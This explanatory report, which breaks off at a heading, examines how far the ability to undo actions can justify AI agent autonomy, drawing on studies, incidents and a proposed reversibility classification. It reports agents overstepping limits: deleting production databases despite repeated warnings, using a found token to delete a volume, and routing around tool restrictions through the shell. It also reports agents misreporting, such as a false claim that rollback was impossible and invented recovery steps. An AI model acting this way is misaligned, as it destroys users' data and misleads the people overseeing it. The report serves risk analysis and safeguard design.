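# Reversibility infrastructure as a condition for AI agent autonomy

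## What reversibility and autonomy mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools, for example to edit files, run programs, change database records or send email. Unlike a chatbot, which answers in text and leaves any action to its reader, an agent acts itself, sometimes hundreds of times on a single request, and some of those actions turn out to be mistakes. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo such a mistake. Autonomy is how much the agent may do before it has to ask or involve a person. The two are connected because asking a person beforehand and undoing the damage afterwards both limit the harm from mistakes. Anyone who puts an agent to work on systems they care about has to work out how far the ability to undo mistakes can replace asking beforehand.

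### One coding task, step by step

Suppose some of a project's automated tests fail, and a programmer opens a coding agent in the project's folder and types "fix the failing tests". *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, uses this request as an example and lists six likely steps: the agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again.

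The language model only takes in and produces text, so it performs none of these steps itself. At the first step, it produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here, the tool runs shell commands, and the argument is the command that starts the tests. A separate program runs the command on the programmer's machine and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, calls this program the harness. The model then produces another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and points out that the main product is often the changed code on the user's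 machine rather than the closing message.

The harness controls whether a tool call runs. It can first check the call against a list of permissions, refuse it, or stop and ask the user. It can also prepare for failure, as Claude Code does by copying a file before editing it so the programmer can restore the earlier version with a couple of keystrokes. Anthropic warns in the same guide that these copies cover only file changes, not databases, outside services or live deployments. If the model at the fifth step had requested a command that emptied a remote database, and the permissions had allowed it, the harness would have run the command with no copy to restore.

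The meaning of "harness" varies a little. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses it only for the instructions and guardrails, and lists the model, tools and environment as the other parts of an agent. The environment, meaning where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach, matters most to reversibility.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. To show how the levels differ, they follow one request through all five, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. The request is for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

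| Level | The user's role | How the research request goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share out a plan. The agent reads and summarises reports, the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can request changes but cannot take over. |
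| 4 | Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data. It stops only when it needs something like a login or a sign-off on the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The names describe the person's role. They are easy to misread because another scale, reproduced in the 2026 compendium *Defining AI Agents*, uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for roles of the AI. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts all five user roles and requires stricter controls at the higher levels.

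On this view, autonomy is separate from ability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on a narrow job. Somebody therefore chooses an agent's autonomy level, and may choose different levels for different actions. For example, a harness can let an agent read any file but require it to ask before publishing anything.

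At the approver's level, an agent stops only for consequential actions, so it needs a way to identify them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how it should do so. One possible test is whether anyone could undo the action. The essay already leans toward this test in discussing the observer's level, where it allows that careful development may be justified if the agent works in a closed environment and its actions cannot affect the outside world.

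### Three outcomes of a mistaken action

When an agent does the wrong thing, the best outcome is exact restoration, which returns the system to its previous state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The person or program doing the repair must already have the authority to write that state back. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, a private source file that the agent mangled meets all three conditions if the harness copied it first. Returning a system to an earlier recorded state is called a rollback.

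Compensation offsets an action with a new one but doesn't restore the earlier state, so it is a weaker form of reversal. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after an erroneous notification. Similarly, a refund returns a wrongly charged customer's money, but the bank statement still shows two transactions, and a rent payment may have bounced in between. Anyone who relies on compensation has to decide how much lasting effect they can accept.

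For some actions there is no remedy. *Task-State Governance* puts completed financial settlements here, along with the deletion of account archives. A leaked password belongs here too. Its owner can change it, and should, but cannot take back whatever a thief read while it still worked. (Waghmare and Sufi divide the ground more finely, into five classes.)

These outcomes concern the world outside the agent, which is easy to confuse with the agent's record of the conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the two. A harness can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only partly, and how much depends on what the agent did there. For example, an email sent after that point stays sent. Rewinding only the conversation can even make matters worse, because the agent continues with no record of the email.

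### One deletion on three disks

The outcome of a command depends on the circumstances, so deletion is not always dangerous and copying is not always safe. For example, an agent tasked with freeing disk space runs `rm -r measurements`, which deletes a folder of laboratory results that it mistook for temporary files. There is no backup on any other machine.

The first disk uses ZFS, a filesystem that can take snapshots, which are read-only records of the files at one moment. According to Oracle's ZFS manual, the system creates a snapshot almost instantly, and at first it takes up no additional space. As the live files change or disappear, the snapshot keeps referring to the old data, which prevents the system from reusing that space. The owner of the measurements opens last night's snapshot, finds the folder and copies it back. *Protecting your data with snapshots*, a guide from Amazon's cloud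 business, AWS, presents this as something ordinary users can do for single files. Copying the folder back restores exactly what was in it last night, but not results written this morning, which are in no snapshot. The owner could also roll back the whole filesystem, but that would discard every other change since last night, including colleagues' work.

The second disk has no snapshots, but its deleted files may still be recoverable. GNU's manual for its version of the `rm` command warns that recovering a removed file's contents is usually possible. GNU's shorter manual page says only that some of the contents might be recoverable, given enough expertise or time. Nobody can promise beforehand which files will come back, so the chance of recovery is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do without asking.

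The third disk has the same snapshots as the first, and the agent's account has the right to delete them. After deleting the old data to free space, the agent finds that free space has hardly changed, because last night's snapshot still holds that data. The obvious next command is `zfs destroy`, which removes the snapshot and with it the last copy of the measurements. Vanderbilt University's *ZFS howto* warns administrators that if they delete a snapshot before copying it to a backup server, they cannot recover it. No attacker is involved, and each step is reasonable given the goal. Administrators could have prevented the loss by withholding the right to destroy snapshots, which Oracle's *Delegating ZFS Permissions* lists as a separate permission.

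The agent and its first command were the same on all three disks, but the environments differed in rollback capacity, meaning what an environment can restore, how completely, how fast, and for how long after the event. The time limit is easy to forget. According to Oracle's manual, conflicts between separate retention policies sometimes delete older snapshots by accident. A disk can therefore move from the first case towards the second without anyone noticing.

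### How much autonomy agents have in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published count of what agents do. Anthropic had Claude label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval.

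In Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which seems plausible. But an interruption stops only the next action and leaves the last one in place, so a user who watches instead of approving depends more heavily on being able to undo.

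The 0.8% is an estimate based on labels made by Claude. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand, though they validated against internal data where they could. Claude also saw only the context around a call, so it generally could not tell whether a deleted folder was on the first disk or the second. The true share could therefore be higher or lower. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because in validation Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. All the traffic came from a single provider, and nearly half of it was software engineering, where programmers habitually keep old versions.

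Anthropic also judged each call singly, but agents make many calls per task, so a rate that looks negligible per call can add up to a considerable risk over a whole task. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made a hundred calls would have about a 55% chance of doing at least one irreversible thing. Real calls are not independent, though, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer email.

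Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend the analysis, but no later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, is the closest to an update. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their prompts, and only 13.6% stopped it. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Despite these limitations, the results suggest that having a person "in the loop" for 73% of calls may provide less protection than it sounds.

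### The two questions

The first question is whether an agent's autonomy level should depend on how well its environment can roll back changes. Products already do this in a small way. When Claude Code's automatic checker encounters a command that could discard uncommitted work, it looks at the state of git, the tool that keeps a project's earlier versions, to see what would be lost. A general rule would let the agent act alone wherever its deployer, the person or organisation that put it to work, can undo the result, and require human approval for the rest. Waghmare and Sufi favour making recovery assumptions explicit, but they do not let reversibility replace judgements of severity or authority. An action that someone can compensate for later may still hurt people in the meantime.

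The second question is who should check that the rollback works. If an agent is allowed to act because a recovery copy exists, and the copy turns out not to work, the agent may do damage that nobody can undo. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of agent software in real runs, and only 19 described a full recovery. People mostly file such reports when something breaks, so these figures don't give a failure rate, but they are a good reason to test the rollback. The deployer, the vendor that supplies the agent, or the host that stores the deployer's data could run the test. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a stated environment, and such a body might test the rollback as well. None of these parties starts with all the information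 it needs. The vendor knows its harness but has probably never seen the deployer's disks, and the host runs the disks but may not know that one of the accounts on them belongs to an agent.

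## What agents have destroyed and how much was recovered

Zhong and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of the mistakes AI agents make with files. They analysed 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers counted each event once and excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

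They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated harm). The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, compared the two sets of labels on the first hundred and reviewed the rest. The damage figures below come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant information.

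### Damage, recovery and awareness

The most common kind of damage was wrongly writing to files, which agents did in 44% of the cases, for example by replacing source code with placeholders or cutting files to zero length. They deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%, so a safeguard that watches only for deletion would miss more than half of the cases. In 42%, the harm also reached beyond the project folder, to system files, the user's other documents or stored secrets. Programmers who rely on git could not use it to restore those files, because it keeps earlier versions only of project files it has been told to track.

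Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of the cases were easy to repair, for example with one git command. Another 29% took substantial effort, such as a restore from backups. The other 40% were unrecoverable, with 23% being total losses, such as personal files with no backup, and 17% partial losses, such as work the programmer had not yet committed to git. The examples suggest that, except for leaks, the outcome depended heavily on which copies happened to exist.

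In 68% of the cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps.

Users did better, with 83% noticing at once, 10% noticing later and 8% staying unaware (figures rounded). The cases in the last group are in the data only because security researchers reported them, and they typically involved the silent theft of credentials. People can't report damage they haven't noticed, so the true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher. A deployer with only two days to undo a mistake can't count on the agent to tell them in time.

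### Causes

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one. The harness was a contributing cause in 218 of them, the model in 168 and the user's review of the agent's requests in 105.

The model's most common failure, in 130 reports, was taking an action that did not match what the user wanted. Some of these mistakes were tiny. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell reads `~` as shorthand for that folder. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction. In other cases the harness had dropped it while condensing a long session, so a better model would not have helped. Another 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

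Harnesses have guardrails against such mistakes, but agents often got around them without any sign of an attack. In 77 reports, the harness restricted one tool and the agent did the same thing through the shell. In 52, the harness checked a command's text but missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks `rm` does not stop a short Python program that deletes the same file. Strict rules could also backfire. One user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

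Eighty reports involved automatic approval of the agent's actions. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever code is in that script.

### Why the reports give no rate of loss

These figures can't be used to calculate the risk of letting an agent work alone. A rate of loss per task requires both the number of losses and the number of tasks, and public reports give neither. Suppose two products have 50 reports each, but one has carried out a million tasks and the other a hundred million. If their users are equally likely to report a loss, the first product is a hundred times as risky per task. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot therefore don't show which product is riskier. The difference may reflect how many people use each one, what they use it for and where they complain.

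The recovery figures have a similar problem. People mostly report mistakes they cannot easily fix, so 40% probably overstates the share of all mistakes that are permanent. Unnoticed damage biases the figure in the other direction by an unknown amount. The causes also come only from cases in which guardrails failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often guardrails work. The study does establish that agents make many kinds of damaging mistakes and that some people had no usable copy when a mistake happened.

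For individual cases, we can ask more specifically what the agent destroyed, what recovery copy existed, whether the agent's credentials (the keys and logins it could use) gave it access to that copy, and how much was recovered.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. By SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop making changes, but the warnings were only text in the conversation and Replit had no way to enforce them. Unknown to Lemkin, development and production also shared one database, so the agent's everyday access included the live records.

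A recovery copy existed because Replit had a rollback feature. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes as well as code. But the agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin first repeated this claim and then reported that the rollback had worked. According to SFist (2025), Replit confirmed that a backup had restored the database and attributed the agent's claim to hallucination. Lemkin and Replit agree that the database was recovered, but they leave open whether the agent could have deleted the earlier versions.

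SaaStr blames the false claim partly on the agent not having access to Replit's backup documentation. If Lemkin had believed the claim, he would in effect have lost the data, even though Replit still had a good copy on its servers. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate development and production databases and improvements to rollback.

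### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company's host. It found a token, a string that authorises requests, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. A single request, sent with the general-purpose program `curl`, deleted the database in nine seconds.

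Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, and Crane believed they were gone too. The newest backup PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while people were arriving to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

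Crane announced that the data had been recovered in a post dated 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the customer got all its data back. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not customers set up their own, and Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. The agent's token gave it access to the live data and apparently to the backups stored with it, but not to everything Railway held.

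Later accounts have garbled the case. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud, and then went looking for the backups. The AWS claim is almost certainly wrong, because Crane and Abdelwahab, who had reason to disagree, both describe a Railway token and print the same request to Railway. The agent also had no need to look for the backups, since that one request affected both the database and the backups. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token can do, but Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious.

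The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records "significant data loss". A researcher who relied on it would count the loss as permanent. Recovery percentages also call for caution because public reports often date from the first hours after an incident.

PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. Eleven days earlier, a customer had asked for help after deleting the wrong volume with the same kind of request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. After PocketOS, Abdelwahab announced that deletions through the API, the interface for programs, would have the same 48-hour window. But in June, after another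 customer deleted a live project with Railway's command-line tool, support replied that command-line and API deletions still took effect immediately (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). Perhaps the new window covers only some deletions, or the support team may have been mistaken, but in either case customers could not safely rely on the announcement.

Recovery also depends on the kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer had lost the tables inside a database while the volume stayed intact. The customer cited PocketOS, asked for the same rescue, and was told on the forum that Railway's safeguards cover the loss of a volume but not commands run inside a database. None of these three customers mentions an agent, but an agent with the same access could issue the same commands.

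### A live database in place of a scratch one, July 2026

The next case comes from a single Reddit post by a developer, which Antipov (2026) retold in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself.

The damage came from `prisma migrate diff`, a harmless-sounding command that a filter for the word "delete" would not have caught. Prisma is a tool for managing a database's structure, and this command compares two versions of that structure. To do so, it can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved change files. The agent gave it the address of the live database as the shadow. Prisma emptied the live database, as designed, and started rebuilding it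 from outdated change files. All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old files did not include them.

This agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and data that survived elsewhere, but still had to rebuild the site and replace what was missing. Antipov does not explain where the backups were or whether the agent could have reached them. The site was a personal project, so the developer mostly lost time.

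### Files on people's own computers

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and other coverage rely on it. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it came across junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them out of the test environment into the working files.

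The project had a git history, but the same incident damaged it beyond recovery. By default, git keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite it there like any other file. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. If they read the post correctly, this developer was in the worst position of all the cases here, because the history needed to undo the mistake was on the same disk, where the same command could damage it.

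A user in OpenAI's forum reports a similar incident in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, which is also one person's account. The user asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder, and it deleted about 700 GB from the main drive. The user noticed only when error messages appeared, and hoped that file-recovery software could recover some of the data.

On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while renumbering pages, according to Cross (2026) in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports the deletion. Cross writes that the files were recovered only because Dropbox, a file-storage service, kept a version history that Claude could not reach. The agent had much the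 same power over the working files as in the September case, but here the older versions survived on someone else's servers.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from October 2026, describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, along with months of work. Even a successful restore could come too late for the show's release date.

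### What the losses have in common

In all five cases in the table, the agent used access that someone had given it or left where it could find it, and no attacker was involved. The owners seem to have learned only after the damage what they could restore, and the first assessments at both Replit and PocketOS were too pessimistic.

The best outcomes came where a service provider held a copy that survived the agent's actions. Five cases that made the news can't prove a general rule, especially since the evidence for three of them is thin. But an agent can't damage a copy that its credentials don't allow it to change, even if it misunderstands the situation.

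| Case | Recovery copy | Could the agent reach it? | What came back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Vendor's rollback feature | Unclear, but the copy survived | The database | Owner and vendor agree |
| PocketOS | Backups in the same volume, plus copies held by the host | The first apparently yes, the host's off-site copies no | All the data, after about three days | Owner and host agree |
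| Supabase database | Backups and data kept elsewhere | Unclear | Most of it, with manual rebuilding | One Reddit post |
| 48,218 files | Git history on the same machine | Yes | Git history lost, fate of the files unclear | One deleted Reddit post |
| Professor's notes | Dropbox version history | No | The files | Press reports, with one source for the recovery |

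## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A deployer can work out much of what is recoverable by listing everything the agent could do and asking how to undo each action. It makes sense to do this before granting any permissions, because the answers help the deployer decide which ones are safe to grant.

### Listing what the agent can do

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside systems. A program called a server offers the tools, and the harness passes the model's tool calls to it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a harness ask any server for a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. Agents increasingly use tools that act rather than only read. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis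 by Stein of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

The list can depend on the credentials used to request it, so the deployer should request it with the agent's own credentials, not an administrator's. The list can also change over time. Some servers don't announce changes, so the deployer has to recheck their lists periodically.

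A list of the agent's tools leaves out actions the agent can take indirectly. A shell is a single tool, but the agent can use it to run any program and use any credential it finds. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would not have appeared on any list of tools. A complete inventory therefore also includes the credentials the agent can reach and what each one permits.

### The protocol's safety labels

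In the Model Context Protocol, a tool's entry can carry four optional safety labels, called annotations. *Class ToolAnnotations* defines them and their default values.

| Label | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things, for example delete or overwrite | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
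| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

None of these labels shows whether a call can be undone. A tool that posts a public message only adds something, but the post can't be fully undone once people have read it. "Idempotent" is especially easy to misread. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so a tool that permanently deletes files can correctly be labeled idempotent.

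The labels may also be false, because the server's own developers write them. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The specification therefore requires harnesses to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Most tools have no labels. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found them on only 325 of 1,856 tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 70% of the destructive tools on servers from the protocol's official registry neither carry a destructive label nor ask for confirmation, though the 95% interval is wide (43% to 88%). They also traced the code of 41 open-source harnesses and developer kits. The destructive label had no effect in 39 of them, and 32 had no approval step by default.

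Stricter defaults would let fewer destructive calls run without approval, but they would also prompt users more often about harmless ones. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs the call would run without anyone's approval. If every application asked before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. For tools that looked destructive but were harmless, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly all prompts, so more prompts may not add much protection.

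Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which summarises the protocol's July 2026 revision, lists no change to the labels. A group with members from GitHub, OpenAI and Microsoft is discussing whether to extend them. One open question in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* is whether a label should be able to change between calls.

### Five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose a finer scale, which they call Reversibility Classes.

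| Class | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes. |
| R1 | Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the acting party can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change. |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an equivalent state that the deployer accepts, at a limited and predictable cost. |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects also belong here. |
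| R4 | Irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate. |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three requirements of exact restoration. If it fails any of them, it belongs in a higher class. For example, if an audit log contains every old value in a database but only an administrator can write those values back, the agent's changes to the database belong in R3 because someone else has to repair its mistakes. A call with several effects belongs in the class of its least reversible effect.

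An action's reversibility class describes what happens when the tool call succeeds as requested. It covers an agent asking to delete the wrong folder, but not a malfunctioning tool deleting a folder the agent didn't specify.

### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. If an agent shares a confidential folder with the wrong person and withdraws access ten minutes later, this restores the original permissions, but the person may already have read the folder.

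For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. When a notification is incidental, such as the email a calendar automatically sends to guests after an agent moves a meeting, they class only the change to the calendar. They admit that the line between intended delivery and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

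*Revisable by Design*, which has four classes, counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Its test, unlike the other scheme's, is whether the agent can still reach an outcome that its user accepts. A correction achieves that if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it achieves very little if the email sent a patient's medical details to a stranger. A deployer has to grant permission before knowing which email the agent will write, so R4 seems the better starting point. The deployer can still make an exception for email that goes only to colleagues, since it discloses nothing to outsiders.

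Undoing an action can also cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests on files, Git repositories and SQLite databases, restoring the earlier state sometimes erased work that someone had done since.

### Arguments, unknown calls and saved copies

A call's class often depends on its arguments. For example, a file-editing tool changes nothing if the call is only for a preview. Waghmare and Sufi first give each tool the class of its broadest effect. An ordered list of rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, and the first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the call keeps the tool's original class.

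A rule that lowers an action's class should match only a narrow form known to be safe. Checking that dangerous words are absent is not enough, because a filter for `rm`, for example, misses other ways of deleting a file. Even a database query that starts with `SELECT`, the usual command for reading, can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their rules, and the software gave the expected class every time. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

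A call defaults to R4 if neither the registry nor a trusted label covers it. A gap in the inventory then means the deployer handles an extra approval request instead of losing a database.

Saving the earlier state before an action runs can lower the action's class. The deployer declares what the harness will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The harness must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs, or the call returns to its original class. Overwriting a private file can move from R4 to R1 this way. Restoring a file doesn't reverse a payment, a change of access rights, a disclosure or an automatic process that the edit sets off, so a saved copy cannot lower the class of any of those. The deployer is responsible for making the copy and checking that it is complete, since the classification software does neither.

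### Eight calls of a customer-service agent

The table applies the criteria to eight calls that an agent handling customers' requests for an invented online shop might make. The last column shows the class each call would get from the protocol's labels under Waghmare and Sufi's conversion, if the labels were accurate. The conversion puts read-only tools in R0 and open-world tools in R4. The remaining tools go in R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they are not.

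| Call | Class | Reason | From labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | R0 | It changes nothing. | R0 |
| Rewrite a staff-only note after saving the old text | R1 | The agent can put the old text back, and no outsider sees the note. | R3 |
| Cancel an order that the warehouse has not packed | R2 | The agent can place it again at the old price, under a new order number. | R3 |
| Refund $40 to a customer's card | R3 | Getting the money back takes the customer's cooperation. | R4 |
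| Change the email address that a customer logs in with | R3 | It changes who has access to the account. | R3 |
| Delete a customer's account when no copy exists | R4 | Nobody can restore the record. | R3 |
| Email a customer about an order | R4 | An outsider receives the content. | R4 |
| Use an unlabelled tool that appeared on the server yesterday | R4 | Nobody has classed it yet. | R4 |

A refund is a standard example of compensation for a wrong charge, but a wrong refund has no equally simple remedy, because the shop generally can't charge the card again without the customer's consent. If the shop instead gave store credit that the customer couldn't spend until the next day, the agent could cancel a mistaken credit before it could be spent, which would put the call in R2.

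The deletion could also change category. If deleted accounts stayed in a recycle bin for 30 days, the call would be in R1 if the agent could restore them and in R3 if only an administrator could. *Revisable by Design* recommends this kind of redesign. It argues that better tools, unlike a better model or planner, can make an action easier to undo after the agent has taken it.

The labels put four of the eight calls in a different class, even though every label is accurate. They can't record that a copy exists, so they put rewriting the note, which the agent can undo in a moment, in the same class as permanently deleting an account.

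### The registry and its review

Waghmare and Sufi have drafted classes for 536 real tools from 20 servers, with help from AI. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the tools that change anything are in R4. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actual calls are irreversible, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it.

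Waghmare and Sufi could compare the registry's draft class with the class derived from the labels for 481 of the tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and the label-derived class was higher for 85 of them and lower for 33. Most of the tools with matching classes are read-only. Among the 178 tools that the registry places above R0, the label-derived class differed for 95, or 53%. One reason is that no combination of labels expresses compensation, so R2 can never be derived from them. If a deployer required approval from R2 upwards, the choice of scheme would change whether 61 tools needed it. Of these, 20 would need approval only under the registry's classes and 41 only under the label-derived ones. Neither scheme is known to be correct, so these aren't counts of errors.

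Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. These ratings matched the draft in 75 cases (51%), were higher in 67 and lower in 6. Sufi is one of the registry's two creators and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, some of which contained mistakes. No independent person rated the tools, so the 51% agreement doesn't measure the accuracy of either the registry or Sufi's ratings.

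The sample also overrepresents the difficult classes. It includes every tool in R1 and R2, which make up a third of the sample but only 9% of the registry. Adjusting for this raises the match to about 74%, which still measures agreement rather than accuracy.

The result for R1 is the most worrying, because deployers rely on this class when they let an agent act first and repair mistakes later. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, Sufi kept one in R1 and moved the other 30 to higher classes. Some of the differences between the ratings and the draft depended on whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. Deployers can answer both questions for their own systems, but the maintainers of a public registry have to guess. It seems safer for deployers to test a published R1 rating before relying on it.

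### Replaying recorded runs

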